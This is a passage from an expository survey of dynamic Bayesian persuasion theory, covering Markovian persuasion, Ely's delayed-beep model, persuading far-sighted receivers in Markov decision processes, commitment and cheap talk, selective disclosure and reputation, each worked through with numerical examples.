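In the second round he invests with probability 0.6 × 0.92 + 0.4 × 0.12 = 0.6, the same as in the first. His runs of investment last 12.5 rounds on average, and the gaps between them last a little over eight.

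No policy can do better than 60 per cent in any round, the same limit the prosecutor faced with the same prior and cutoff. Whatever the adviser has disclosed before, the investor's beliefs must average to the actual probability of a good market, which stays at 0.3, so they can reach the cutoff of 0.5 at most 60 per cent of the time.

The greedy policy reaches this limit in every round. When the investor starts a round with a belief p of 0.5 or less, he invests with probability 2p. He never starts above 0.46, and his starting beliefs average 0.3, so on average he invests with probability 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. Because the limit applies to each round separately, the adviser's patience makes no difference.

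An informational advantage takes several rounds to recover after full disclosure. If she reveals the state fully in the first round and is greedy afterwards, he invests with probability 30 per cent in that round, then 38, 45, 50, 55 and 58 per cent in the next five. The probability returns to 60 per cent only in the seventh round, so disclosing fully once lowers her expected fees in six rounds.

The result also depends on the investor not seeing his own returns. If he learned the state at the end of every round, he would start the next round believing the market was good with probability 0.86 after a good market and 0.06 after a bad one. The sender could then get him to invest in only 38 per cent of rounds. Like the judge, the investor gains nothing from the greedy policy.

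### Other starting points and the value of patience

If the investor's belief starts at 0.9, the adviser should say nothing for five rounds. His belief falls from 0.9 to 0.78, 0.68, 0.61 and 0.55, and he invests each time. In the sixth round it drops just below one half, and she begins to advise him. If his belief starts at 0.06, he invests 12 per cent of the time in the first round, 22 per cent in the second and eventually close to 60 per cent.

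An adviser who cares about later rounds therefore has a higher discounted payoff when the investor starts out gloomy and a lower one when he starts out hopeful. In *On the Monotonicity and Rate of Convergence of the Markovian Persuasion Value*, Shaiderman (2025) proves, for any finite number of states and far more general payoffs, that a more patient sender never has a higher payoff if the receiver starts from the long-run odds. So the payoff from repeated advice from that starting point is at most the best single-round payoff, which is given by the concave envelope.

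In his proof, the receiver forgets all past messages at random times. If the receiver's belief starts at the long-run odds, forgetting returns it there and the problem begins again. Planning for the time until the next memory loss is like discounting the future, and more frequent memory loss corresponds to less patience.

### When the greedy policy is best

Renault and colleagues prove that with two states the greedy policy is optimal for every starting belief and every discount factor, even in markets where a good round makes the next one more likely to be bad. If states tend to persist and the long-run odds are good enough for the investor, the advisor has to persuade him only once. After that, his belief never falls below the cutoff, so she can stay silent.

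For more than two states, Renault and colleagues study chains like the one in the example, in which the state either carries over or is redrawn at random from fixed odds. They prove that the greedy policy is optimal for any number of states if the investor's initial belief matches those odds. The proof uses the same averaging argument that gave the 60 per cent limit, which works because the greedy policy keeps his beliefs in a region where the chance of investment is a linear function of belief. The argument also covers a range of starting beliefs around the long-run odds.

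From any other starting belief, the adviser has an optimal policy that becomes greedy after some finite time, though the paper leaves open whether there is a fixed limit on how long this takes. Starting from the long-run odds makes sense if the market has been running for years before the adviser and investor meet. A recent shock that both know about would give the investor a different starting belief.

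### A case where the adviser should wait

With three states, the greedy policy can fail. As a numerical version of Renault and colleagues' counterexample, suppose investing returns 99 in a boom, −1 in a lull and −99 in a slump. In each round, the state carries over with probability one half and otherwise becomes a lull. The investor initially assigns a probability of 2 per cent to a boom and 98 per cent to a slump.

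A greedy adviser recommends investing in every boom and in an equal number of slumps, so the investor invests in 4 per cent of cases. In the other 96 per cent, he learns that the market is in a slump and never invests again, because no boom can follow. The adviser's discounted payoff is therefore at most 4 per cent.

Suppose instead that she says nothing in the first round. The odds then become 1 per cent boom, 50 per cent lull and 49 per cent slump. In the second round she tells him only whether there is a slump. If there is none, which has a probability of 51 per cent, his expected return is positive and he invests. With a discount factor of one half, the second round has a quarter of the total weight, so that round alone earns her more than 12 per cent.

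The chance of a boom persuades the receiver, but that chance is limited. In the first round, each boom can offset only one slump. By the second round, many slumps have turned into lulls, and each boom can offset 99 lulls. The greedy policy uses up the booms in the first round, when each one offsets the least.

In this version a boom never returns, but Renault and colleagues show that the result still holds after a small change that lets booms return occasionally. They also show that waiting and then acting greedily is not always optimal. In their example, every optimal policy sometimes spreads the investor's beliefs in a way the greedy policy never would.

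They regard such cases as rare. In these chains with three states, the greedy policy is always optimal if only one state is bad. If two are bad, it is optimal unless good states are so scarce in the long run that they cannot make up for even the milder bad state. Even then, they say, it can fail only if the adviser is very patient, the state is very persistent and the two bad states have similar losses. Their own counterexample does not fit this claim, because the state carries over only half the time, one loss is far larger than the other, and the adviser need not be patient.

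### Beeps

Ely (2017) independently worked out a similar theory in *Beeps*. His main example is a worker who stops to check his e-mail once he thinks it likely enough that a message is waiting. His employer, who wants him to keep working, can see when an e-mail arrives and chooses in advance a rule for when the computer will beep.

E-mails arrive at random, k per hour on average. If the worker hears nothing and expects to hear nothing, he puts the probability that one is waiting after t hours at 1 − e⁻ᵏᵗ. He stops when this passes a cutoff c, which happens at time

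t* = −ln(1 − c) ÷ k.

If the computer never beeps, he works for exactly this long. If it beeps as soon as an e-mail arrives, he knows that there is none as long as it is silent, so he works until the first e-mail, which arrives after 1/k hours on average.

A random beep sounds for each e-mail with probability z. Silence is now weaker evidence, so he grows suspicious, but more slowly than without any beeps. He stops at the first beep or when his suspicion reaches the cutoff. In the online appendix, Ely calculates that he works on average for

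[1 − (1 − c)^(z/(1 − z))] ÷ (kz) hours.

The best policy is a delayed beep, which sounds t* hours after the first e-mail arrives. The worker hears nothing for the first t* hours and keeps working. After that, he can infer from continued silence that no e-mail arrived more than t* hours ago. The probability that one has arrived since then is exactly c, so he keeps working. He stops only when he hears the beep, after an average of t* + 1/k hours.

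The next table works out these times for one e-mail an hour and a cutoff of one half.

| Policy | Average time until he checks |
|---|---|
| No beep | 42 minutes |
| Immediate beep | 60 minutes |
| Random beep, half of e-mails | 60 minutes |
| Best random beep, about 79% of e-mails | 70 minutes |
| Delayed beep | 102 minutes |

With the immediate beep, the worker's belief that an e-mail is waiting stays at zero, which is lower than the employer needs. The delayed beep is also truthful, but it lets the belief rise to the cutoff and then holds it there. This is again the greedy policy, in which the employer stays silent while the worker is willing to work and from then on moves his belief either to the cutoff or to certainty.

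Ely's method also shows why the immediate beep is not optimal. Under that policy, the employer's payoff is a linear function of the worker's belief. Substituting this function into the right-hand side of the dynamic programming equation gives a different function, so the linear one cannot be the solution. Repeating the substitution leads to the payoff from the delayed beep.

If the worker checks only when he suspects that at least two e-mails are waiting, the beep should follow the second e-mail, with a delay that shrinks over the day. Early on, he infers from the silence that the inbox was nearly empty a while ago. Later, he thinks that one e-mail has probably been there for some time, so the count could soon reach two. With the same rate and cutoff, the delay starts at about 101 minutes and falls towards 42.

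In another variant, a waiting e-mail can also disappear, perhaps because a colleague deals with it. If the long-run chance of a waiting e-mail is at or below the cutoff, the employer can stop sending messages once the worker's belief reaches the cutoff, and he will keep working forever. If that chance is above the cutoff, she needs a second message to bring him back after he has stopped. She sends it whenever the inbox empties, and sometimes while an e-mail is still waiting, just often enough that the message lowers his belief to exactly the cutoff.

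### More than two actions

The investor and the worker each have two actions. Ely shows that with a third action, the greedy policy may no longer be optimal, even with two states. Suppose the worker produces 5/4 an hour when he is certain that there is no e-mail, 1 when the probability of one is positive but at most one half, and nothing when it is higher. The employer's best policy is then to send messages that keep him certain for a while, go silent, and finally use the delayed beep.

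In *Markovian Persuasion with Two States*, Ashkenazi-Golan, Hernández and colleagues (2022) give a general solution for a receiver whose action rises in steps with his belief. The solution applies when periods are so short that time is nearly continuous. Their example is a seller whose wine changes in quality with the climate. Buyers order more cases when they think the wine is better, and each further case is worth less to the seller.

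When buyers think the wine is worse than its long-run average, the sender should be greedy, which means moving their belief to one of the two nearest points at which orders change. When they think it is better than average, their opinion will sink anyway, and messages that sometimes lower it make it sink sooner. The sender should then stay silent while their belief is just above one of these points. When their belief is close to the next point up, the gain from a larger order outweighs the loss from their opinion sinking sooner, and the sender should send messages that sometimes raise it to that point.

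### A sender who is still learning

The advisers so far have known the state. *Persuading while Learning* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2025) studies a sender who learns it gradually. In its example, a government promotes a new vaccine that may be highly or only moderately effective. The government wants everyone vaccinated early in either case, but people accept the vaccine only if they think it is likely enough to be highly effective. Trial results reach the government one at a time, and it commits in advance to a rule for releasing what it has learned.

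The vaccine does not change, so people's beliefs do not drift. Once the government has persuaded one group, it can stay silent, and later groups will accept on the same evidence. The government only has to decide when to make its first recommendation. Waiting delays the benefit but lets the government learn more first.

One of their examples has two periods. The two levels of effectiveness are equally likely, and people need to be 72 per cent sure of the higher one. The first trial has a 75 per cent chance of giving the right answer, and the second has an 80 per cent chance.

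A greedy government recommends the vaccine after every favourable first result and about 6 per cent of unfavourable ones. It persuades people in the first period with probability 25/47, or 53 per cent. If it fails, it cannot persuade anyone later, because a favourable second result after an unfavourable first one raises the probability of high effectiveness to only 57 per cent.

If the government waits for both results and both are favourable, the vaccine is 92 per cent likely to be highly effective. This is well above what people require, so the government can also recommend the vaccine in many cases where the results are mixed. It then persuades people with probability 64 per cent, but a period late. If late acceptance is worth 60 per cent as much as early acceptance, the greedy policy is best. At 90 per cent, the government should recommend the vaccine early in some cases and late in others,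 and at 96 per cent it should wait for both results.

Saving up favourable results is worthwhile only when the second trial is of middling quality, so a better second trial does not always strengthen the case for waiting. If the second trial is uninformative, waiting is pointless. If it reveals the truth, the government persuades people with a total probability of 69 per cent whether it is greedy or waits, so it has no reason to wait.

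Arieli and colleagues prove that the government should recommend the vaccine only when its belief lies in some interval around the public's cutoff, provided that better information today still leaves the government better informed after the next result. This condition is mild and holds when trials are independent given the truth. The interval can exclude very strong evidence as well as weak evidence. The government may hold back its best news because it can combine that news with more doubtful cases later.

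They also find that the greedy policy is optimal for a sufficiently impatient sender whose belief moves up or down one step at a time. Suppose every trial is right with probability a, the public's cutoff is one half and the government's belief starts below it. The greedy policy is then optimal if the discount factor is at most a² + (1 − a)², which is 0.625 for 75 per cent accuracy and 0.82 for 90 per cent. The policy has the same effect as publishing every result until the government's belief is one step below the cutoff, and distorting the results only at that point.

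We don't yet know whether a more patient government should also be greedy if it starts with no private information. If it starts with some, the greedy policy can fail. For small, equal steps and a discount factor above about 0.71, Arieli and colleagues construct a case in which the government should wait one period, then pool its strongest evidence with a belief that has moved closer to the cutoff.

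## Repeated advice when the receiver's choices change what comes next

In the last section, the investor's choices did not affect the market. Often, though, the receiver's action determines what he faces next. A driver who follows a ride-hailing company's suggestion to wait at the airport will be there when the next request comes in, and the company may care more about having him there than about his next fare. The sender then has to consider both the immediate payoff from each recommendation and the situation it leads to.

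### Situations, moves and hidden states

Gan and colleagues model this as a Markov decision process, the standard description of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly and whose actions affect what follows. It consists of a set of situations, a set of actions, the rewards, and a probability P(y | x, a) that action a in situation x leads to situation y. Both parties always know the current situation. Each situation also has a hidden state θ, such as the traffic on the roads, which chance draws afresh at every step from odds that both parties know. Only the sender sees it. (Gan and colleagues use "state" for the situation and call θ the "external parameter".)

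The sender announces a signalling scheme for each situation. At each step she observes θ and sends a signal, the receiver acts, both collect their rewards, and the process moves to the next situation. She maximises her total reward over time, discounted by a factor of δ per step.

Because θ is new at every step, the current signal gives the receiver no information about the next hidden state. The adviser in the last section lost some of her informational advantage whenever she disclosed anything. Here she regains all of it at the next step, and only the receiver's position carries over.

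### Why a myopic receiver keeps the problem simple

A myopic receiver considers only today's reward, so whether he will follow a given recommendation scheme in situation x depends only on the odds and rewards in x. The sender can therefore work out the set of obedient schemes for each situation separately, before deciding what to do in the others.

She can then treat the whole problem as if she were the only person making decisions. In each situation she picks one scheme from the obedient set, and her best total reward from that situation, V(x), satisfies

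V(x) = max Σ_θ Σ_a μ(θ | x) φ(a | θ) [ s(x, θ, a) + δ Σ_y P(y | x, a) V(y) ],

where μ(θ | x) gives the odds of the hidden state in x and the maximum is over the obedient schemes φ. This is the one-shot linear program with a single change. In place of her payoff from an action stands the bracket, which adds the discounted value of the next situation to today's reward. If δ is one half, an action that earns her 1 and leads to a situation worth 4 counts as 3. She would rather recommend it than an action that earns her 2 and leads nowhere. The obedience constraints are the same as before, because the receiver ignores the part she has added.

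The values V(y) are unknown, so the sender has to find them all together. For an ordinary Markov decision process, a linear program can do this by finding the smallest values V(x) that are at least as large as the right-hand side for every available choice. Here each situation offers infinitely many obedient schemes, so the program has infinitely many constraints. Gan and colleagues handle them with the ellipsoid method, which Dughmi and Xu used for the auction tests. For any proposed values, the sender solves the one-shot program in each situation and checks whether some scheme earns more than the proposed V(x). The calculation takes polynomial time. Gan and colleagues also derive a compact linear program that is more practical to run.

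### An example with three situations

Gan and colleagues illustrate the difference between receivers with a small example. This table uses their rewards with new labels. At the start, the hidden state makes either "left" or "right" the correct move, with equal probability.

| Situation | Action | Receiver's reward | Sender's reward | Next situation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Left or right, if correct | 1 | 1 | Halfway |
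| Start | Left or right, if wrong | −1 | 0 | Halfway |
| Start | Quit | 0.1 | 0 | End |
| Halfway | Go back | 0 | 0 | Start |
| Halfway | Go on | 0.1 | 10 | End |

Nobody earns anything after the end, and both parties discount each step by one half.

Without advice, the receiver earns 0 on average by guessing between left and right, so he quits for 0.1 and the sender gets 0. If she tells a myopic receiver the correct move, he makes it and reaches the halfway point. He continues from there because 0.1 is more than 0. The sender earns 1 + ½ × 10 = 6, the most she could earn.

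This plan fails if the receiver is far-sighted. At the halfway point, he knows that going back leads to a place where the sender tells him how to earn 1. If he goes back every time, he earns 1 at every other step, which at the start is worth 1 + ¼ + 1/16 + … = 4/3. From halfway, this is worth half as much, about 0.67, while going on is worth only 0.1, so he never goes on. The sender also earns 4/3.

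At the start, the sender and receiver both want him to make the correct move. Her honest advice there keeps him from finishing.

### Worse advice, or a threat

One remedy is to make the start less attractive. Gan and colleagues suggest that the sender recommend the correct move 10 per cent of the time and a random one otherwise. Her advice is then right 55 per cent of the time and worth 0.1 to the receiver. That is enough to get him moving, because he can also expect 0.1 at the next step. But a return to the start is now worth at most 0.15, or 0.075 from halfway, so he goes on. The sender earns 0.55 + 5 = 5.55. She could raise the accuracy as far as 57.5 per cent without making him go back, which would earn her 5.575.

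The other remedy is for the sender to threaten never to advise the receiver again if he ever disobeys. She tells the truth at the start and, at halfway, advises him to go on. If he went back, he would be at the start without information, where his best option is to quit for 0.1. That is worth 0.05 to him at halfway, so he goes on and she earns the full 6.

*Information Bargaining* (2025) identifies this as a grim-trigger strategy, which in repeated games means that a single breach ends cooperation for good. The sender must remember what the receiver did, which *Stochastic Principal-Agent Problems* (2023) notes is true of punishments in general. She must also be able to commit to the strategy, because if the receiver did go back, staying silent would earn the sender nothing, while resuming her honest advice would earn her at least 4/3.

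### Planning ahead without counting on advice

Gan and colleagues place an "advice-myopic" receiver between the myopic and the far-sighted one. He maximises his total reward over time but assumes that he will get no further advice. At the halfway point he compares 0.1 for going on with 0.05 for going back and quitting, so he goes on without any threat.

This receiver is almost as easy to plan for as a myopic one. He expects to earn in each situation what he could earn there without the sender's advice, and nothing she announces can change that expectation. She can calculate these amounts once, discount them, add them to his immediate rewards, and treat him as a myopic receiver with the adjusted rewards. Her best rule again takes polynomial time to find.

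The threat makes a far-sighted receiver follow any recommendation that an advice-myopic receiver would follow. If he disobeys, he will get exactly what the advice-myopic receiver expects from disobeying, since the sender will give no more advice. If he obeys, he will get at least what the advice-myopic receiver expects from obeying. The sender is therefore sure of the same payoff from both.

### Why far-sighted receivers are hard to plan for

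Gan and colleagues mainly consider rules without memory, under which the advice depends only on the current situation and hidden state. They prove that even approximating the sender's best payoff is NP-hard for such rules when the receiver is far-sighted.

*Persuading Farsighted Receivers in MDPs* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for a fixed number of steps. Its construction, retold here as a story about a courier, shows where the difficulty comes from. Half the time the courier starts at a depot, where he can take a safe job worth 1 to him and nothing to the sender, or set off on a trip worth 1 to her and nothing to him. The trip puts him on a random road, and he drives to whichever of the two towns at its ends he prefers. Otherwise he starts in a random town. In every town, one of two customers will pay him 1, and only the sender knows which. If she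 tells him, he earns 1 and she earns nothing, but if she keeps quiet, he is willing to take a third job worth one half to each of them.

The courier will leave the depot only if every road leads to at least one town where the sender will name the customer. A sender without memory cannot tell how a courier reached a town, so if she names the customer there for couriers from the depot, she must also do so for couriers who started in that town, and each time she loses one half. She therefore wants the smallest set of towns that touches every road. This is the vertex cover problem, which is NP-hard.

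Suppose there are four towns, with a road between every pair. The sender has to name the customer in three of them, and earns 0.56 on average. If she could remember where the courier came from, she would name the customer only when he had made the trip, and would earn 0.75 on any map.

### Keeping a promise in place of a history

Bernasconi and colleagues conclude that memoryless rules are the wrong ones to study when the receiver is far-sighted, because rules with memory can earn the sender more and are easier to compute.

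This is surprising because the number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps. The sender can avoid listing them by carrying forward one number, a promise about how much the receiver will earn from now on if he keeps following her advice. The courier who accepts the trip has a promise of 1, and the one who begins in a town has a promise of 0. At each step she chooses a recommendation and a new promise for every situation that might come next, subject to two conditions:

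- Honesty: today's reward plus the new promises must on average be worth at least the old promise.
- Obedience: following the advice, and then receiving what she has promised, must be at least as good as taking any other action and never getting advice again.

Both conditions refer only to the current step and the next one. The sender can therefore work backwards from the last step, recording the most she can earn in each situation while keeping each possible promise. Bernasconi and colleagues restrict the promises to a fine grid and prove that the method runs in polynomial time. The resulting rule earns her at least as much as the best rule that gives the receiver no reason to disobey, though the receiver may be able to gain a small amount ε by disobeying. *Contracting With a Reinforcement Learning Agent by Playing Trick or Treat* (2024) applies the same technique to contracts in which a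 principal pays a far-sighted agent.

In another of their examples, the sender earns 30 using a rule with memory and 25 using the best rule without memory. They interpret the sender as a ride-hailing platform that wants drivers at a distant airport. Some drivers arrive with a paying passenger and others drive there empty. The platform can give quick, cheap trips to drivers who brought a passenger and save the lucrative trips for those who came empty. If it treated everyone at the airport alike, it could not persuade drivers to go there empty.

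The courier example also shows that a threat may achieve little by itself. At the depot, an advice-myopic courier expects to earn only one half in a town, so he takes the safe job. A sender who plans for him and relies on the threat earns 0.25, a third of what she could earn with promises. Threatening to withhold advice that the receiver already wants gives him no reason to go somewhere he would not have gone without advice.

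### Mistaking a planner for a myopic receiver

A sender rarely knows for certain how far ahead a receiver looks. The next table gives the sender's payoff in the three-situation example for each kind of receiver.

| Sender's rule | Myopic | Advice-myopic | Far-sighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Full disclosure at the start | 6 | 6 | 1.33 |
| Advice that is right 55% of the time | 5.55 | 5.55 | 5.55 |
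| Full disclosure with the threat | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The sender loses more than three quarters of her payoff if she mistakes a far-sighted receiver for a myopic one, but only 0.45 if she makes the opposite mistake and gives a myopic receiver the noisy advice. The threat does not reduce her payoff in either case.

The sender can test a rule designed for a myopic receiver before using it. In each situation, she compares what he would lose today by disobeying with what the advice he could reach that way would be worth to him. At the halfway point, he gives up 0.1 to return to advice worth ten times as much, so even a receiver who valued the next step at a tenth of the present one would go back.

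The receiver's behaviour can also show that he is not myopic. A myopic receiver never turns down a higher immediate reward, so one who keeps going back for no reward when he could have had 0.1 must be thinking about later steps.

Promises fail if the sender makes the opposite mistake and treats a myopic courier as forward-looking, because he takes the safe job whatever she has promised him. If she uses memory, she still earns 0.25 from the couriers who begin in a town, since she never has to keep the promise. Without memory she earns only 0.06, because she reveals the customers' names in three towns and gets no trips in return.

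Ride-hailing can involve both kinds of receiver. An app's users come and go, but its drivers return every day, and Bernasconi and colleagues have the drivers in mind.

### Receivers who know part of the history

So far both parties have known the situation. Iyer, Xu and Zu (2023), in *Markov Persuasion Processes with Endogenous Agent Beliefs*, study a sender who advises a series of myopic receivers, each of whom acts once. Their actions change the hidden state, so a receiver's prior depends on what he knows about earlier receivers. For instance, a driver who dropped off a passenger in a district an hour ago has slightly outdated information about demand there.

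In one example, the hidden state is 0 or 1, and each receiver wants his action to match it. The sender always wants action 1. The state switches with probability 0.8 after action 1 and 0.2 after action 0.

Suppose first that receivers know nothing about the past. If everyone takes action 1, the state is 1 half the time. A receiver who knows only this is indifferent, so he takes action 1 as well. The sender therefore gets the action she wants in every period without disclosing anything.

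If each receiver knows the whole history, he can infer from the last state and action whether the chance of state 1 is now 0.8 or 0.2. If it is 0.8, the sender says nothing and he takes action 1. If it is 0.2, she can persuade him to take action 1 at most 40 per cent of the time. Under her best rule, the chance is 0.8 in a fifth of periods, so her average payoff is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.52.

Iyer and colleagues prove that the sender never does worse when receivers see the history with a longer delay, because she could always tell them the missing part herself. In the example, she can get at least 0.811 with a delay of one period.

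Each of the two extremes can be solved with one linear program, but partial knowledge is much harder. With a delay of one period, a receiver knows what happened two periods ago and has to guess what happened in the last one. His guess depends on the advice the previous receiver got. If that advice depended on older events, so does his belief, and the sender would like to take those events into account. However many past periods her rule uses, his belief also depends on the period before them. The figure of 0.811 comes from a rule that uses four past periods. A rule that uses one past period earns 0.772, and a rule that uses none earns 0.576. Iyer and colleagues could not establish whether any rule with a finite memory is the best.

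For longer delays, they recommend a simpler method that relies on old news becoming less informative. If everyone in the example takes action 1, a receiver who knows the state from two periods ago puts the chance of state 1 at either 32 or 68 per cent. If his news is ten periods old, he puts it at 49.7 or 50.3 per cent. The sender can therefore ignore the history and build a small margin into her advice, so that the receiver follows it whenever his belief is close to the long-run odds. The margin she needs shrinks exponentially as the delay grows. The method requires each action to be the receiver's best choice over some range of beliefs, not just at a single belief.

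In some problems, the sender does equally well whether or not receivers see the history. This holds when her best rule for uninformed receivers produces linearly independent posteriors (with two states, two different posteriors) and every prior that a receiver could form from the last period lies between them. In the last section's market, the greedy policy produced beliefs of 0 and 0.5. An investor who learned that the last round was good would start at 0.86, outside that range, which is why this knowledge made him invest less often. If the state had carried over less than 2/7 of the time instead of 80 per cent, he would never have started above 0.5, and he would still have invested 60 per cent of the time even if he had seen every past return.

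### Paying for patience with information

The prospect of learning more can also persuade a far-sighted receiver to wait. *Persuasion and Optimal Stopping* (Koh, Sanguanmoo and Zhong, 2024) studies this in problems where the receiver acts only once and chooses when. In its version of Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor example, the jury dislikes waiting, and the prosecutor values a long trial as well as a conviction.

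The prosecutor's best one-shot investigation produces the right verdict only 70 per cent of the time, no more often than acquitting everyone would. If it came only at the end of a long trial, a jury would therefore acquit at once rather than wait for it.

To keep the jury waiting, the prosecutor has to make the eventual verdict more accurate. Suppose the jury dislikes each week of waiting as much as a one-percentage-point increase in the chance of a wrong verdict. For a 20-week trial, the verdict must be right 90 per cent of the time, so he must convict 20 fewer innocent people in every hundred cases, which reduces his convictions from 60 to 40. For a 30-week trial, he would have to disclose everything, and no jury would wait longer.

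Evidence can arrive over time, and Koh and colleagues show that the best timing depends on when the prosecutor most values delay. If he prefers long trials that end in conviction, he should look for alibis. Proof of innocence may then turn up at any moment and end the trial, but as long as none does, the jury grows more suspicious until it convicts. If he prefers early convictions, he should look for fingerprints. Proof of guilt may then turn up at any moment, and the jury grows less suspicious while it waits. These results assume that he is fairly risk-averse about the trial's length. When searching for alibis is best, a prosecutor who cares more about conviction runs a shorter trial and leaves the jury less certain at the end.

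In any problem of this kind, the sender can get her best payoff by staying silent until she tells the receiver to stop and names an action. Her silence leaves him with as little information as possible if he stops early. At every date, he must expect to do at least as well by waiting as by acting immediately on what he has inferred from the silence.

The sender may be tempted to depart from this plan partway through. Koh and colleagues prove that another plan always achieves the same payoff without that problem, by having her reveal as much as she can along the way. She cannot take this information back, and a better-informed receiver has less reason to wait, so she can no longer gain by offering him less than she had planned. She therefore only needs to commit for an instant at a time.

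### Information before money

Luo's sender can also pay the receiver, but she loses nothing by withholding money until she has committed to full disclosure. Information costs her no money and helps the receiver choose better, which increases their combined payoff. Rewarding him with information can still hurt her, since a well-informed receiver may stop doing what she wants. Luo proves that a combination of information and payment tomorrow is always at least as good for the sender as the equivalent payment today.

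In the main example, a ride-hailing company wants a driver to accept rides that he would sometimes rather refuse. The best contract is a loyalty programme with two tiers. In the lower tier, the company uses its best one-shot disclosure rule and counts the unwanted rides he accepts. After a random time, it promotes him to the upper tier, where it shows him everything about each ride, pays him, and lets him turn down bad rides without a penalty.

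A myopic driver would not care about promotion, so the company could never get more from him than the one-shot rule allows at the long-run odds. Luo finds that when the driver is not myopic and both sides are very patient, the company can get at least that much. It can always use the one-shot rule, and it may do better because the driver will accept some losses now in return for what he expects to learn later.

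## Whether the adviser will keep to the announced rule

So far the sender has always followed the rule she announced. But a real adviser sees the facts before she speaks, and her clients rarely see how she turns them into advice. Without supervision, she will follow the rule only if it never requires her to say something she would rather not say. The two standard examples differ on this point, and the comparison between them is a new calculation.

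### When the adviser needs commitment

In the market where low, moderate and high stocks are equally common, the adviser has no reason to break the rule if the investor buys whatever she recommends, even if she has promised nothing. When exactly one stock is moderate, she earns 1 by recommending it and nothing by recommending the other. In the remaining states she earns the same either way, so she is willing to toss a coin, as the rule requires. The investor can work this out, so he has good reason to follow her recommendation. She can therefore still get her payoff of 5/9 in an equilibrium of cheap talk. Commitment would only protect her against the babbling equilibrium, in which he ignores her and she gets 1/3.

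In the market where 10 per cent of stocks are low, the adviser does have a reason to break her rule. When one stock is moderate and the other high, she has promised to recommend the high one a sixth of the time, and each time she could earn 1 by recommending the moderate one instead. This happens about 7 per cent of the time. But the investor would expect her to break the rule, and he does not follow an adviser who always recommends moderate stocks over high ones. Without commitment, he therefore ignores her, and no cheap-talk equilibrium earns her more than the 0.45 she gets from silence. Since he gains nothing from her best rule, he has no reason to help her commit to it.

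A small increase in the share of low stocks can eliminate the benefit of commitment. If 14 per cent of stocks are low, commitment raises the adviser's payoff from 0.43 to 0.67. If one in seven (about 14.3 per cent) is low, the obedience constraint no longer limits her, and commitment does not raise her payoff.

Kamenica and Gentzkow's prosecutor faces the same temptation as the adviser in the 10 per cent market. His rule requires him to report that the defendant is innocent in 40 of every 100 cases, although he would like a conviction in each. If he could not commit to the rule, the judge would ignore his reports and acquit everyone, and he would lose the 60 convictions he gets under the rule.

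Kamenica and Lin (2024) show in *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* that, in almost all problems with finitely many states and actions, commitment helps the sender if and only if her best rule has to involve chance. The prosecutor must report exactly 3/7 of innocent defendants as guilty, and the adviser in the 10 per cent market must also randomize her recommendations. With equal odds, the adviser tosses coins but could do just as well by reporting only "moderate" or "not moderate".

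If a best rule gives one fixed message in each state, the receiver almost always strictly prefers the action he takes after each message. If the sender would rather send a different message in some state, she could have chosen a rule that sends it there with a small probability. The receiver would still act as before and she would gain, so the original rule could not have been the best. The sender therefore already prefers the prescribed message in every state.

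With two actions and many states, the adviser has no need for commitment under about a quarter of all possible combinations of preferences. Kamenica and Lin also conclude that if a school gains by committing to a grading policy, it must want to give different grades to students who are alike in every respect that matters to it or to employers.

### Tests whose results the sender cannot fake

Kamenica and Gentzkow show that the prosecutor could still persuade the judge without a legal duty to report the test result, provided that his choice of test is public and he cannot forge the result. The judge knows that a result exists, so if he withholds it, she can assume that it hurts his case.

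A sender may also not need the publicity. *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment* (Arieli and Stewart, 2026) studies a sender who runs tests in private and shows only the results she likes. The receiver doesn't know how many tests she could run. In the paper's example, a company's product is equally likely to be good or bad, and buyers adopt it only if they are at least 75 per cent sure that it is good. With full commitment, the company would use a test that passes every good product and a third of bad ones, and buyers would adopt the product two thirds of the time.

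Now suppose that the company works in secret, and that after each test there is an even chance that it can run another. It chooses a stricter test, which passes only a fifth of bad products, repeats it as often as possible and publishes a pass if it gets one. A bad product then has a one-third chance of passing at least once. If buyers assumed that the company had run only one test, a pass would make them 83 per cent sure that the product was good. Because they allow for hidden failures, they are only 75 per cent sure, and they adopt the product as often as before.

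This result has two conditions. First, the sender must always be able to run at least one test. Second, the receiver must be able to punish unexpected disclosures by taking an action that the sender likes no better, in any state, than the actions she hopes for. The second condition always holds when the sender cares only about the action. It fails for the stock adviser because whichever stock the investor buys might be the moderate one. It would hold if he could leave his money in a savings account that earned her nothing.

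Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, are less optimistic because they assume that a receiver who sees proof believes it. In their model, the sender runs one public test and may then run hidden ones. Suppose her payoff equals the receiver's action, and he chooses 2 if he thinks the state is as likely to be good as not, and 3 if he is at least two thirds sure it is good. If the public test leaves him thinking the probability of a good state is one half, she can secretly find out the state and publish the proof only if the state is good. He knows this, so if he is sufficiently unsure how many tests she can run, she may be unable to reach her commitment payoff.

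The prosecutor avoids the problem because a judge who is 50 per cent sure of guilt already convicts, so further proof of guilt would add nothing. Arieli and Stewart find that their result still holds under the stricter treatment of evidence, given an equivalent condition, when the sender cares only about the action.

This is a practical concern in medicine, where companies must register some drug trials in advance but can run others later. Dai and colleagues cite a study of 4,209 trials with results due in 2018 and 2019, which found that only about 41 per cent of the trials reported within the one-year limit. If the receiver knew exactly how many extra tests the sender could run, the sender could prove she was hiding no results by running that many uninformative tests and showing him all the results.

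### Reputation with a stream of clients

An adviser may also keep to her announced rule so that later clients will believe her. Best and Quigley (2017), in *Persuasion for the Long Run*, study a seller who meets a new customer in every round. A third of her items are good, and a customer buys if he thinks the item is at least as likely to be good as bad. If she had committed to a rule, she would recommend all the good items and half the bad ones, and sell two thirds of the time. She has made no commitment, but each customer can see how her earlier recommendations turned out.

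Reputation can keep the adviser honest. If customers stop listening after a single lie, she gains 1 now by lying but loses 1/3 in each later round, so she has no reason to lie if she values the next round at least three quarters as much as this one.

If only the threat of being ignored keeps the adviser to the announced rule, the rule cannot earn her more than honesty does. To recommend only half of her bad goods, she must be indifferent between recommending a bad good and not. Recommending one earns her 1 at once, so customers must make her lose exactly 1 later by ignoring her advice for a while. If they punished her less, she would lie every time. Her lies therefore earn her nothing on balance, and she averages 1/3, the same as if she were honest.

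Best and Quigley prove that, outside knife-edge cases, a patient sender whose payoff depends only on what customers do reaches her commitment payoff if and only if customers later learn the exact facts and her best rule prescribes a single message in each state. The second condition would hold if customers chose how much to order and their orders rose ever faster with their confidence. Her best rule would then be full honesty, and nobody would have to punish her for lying.

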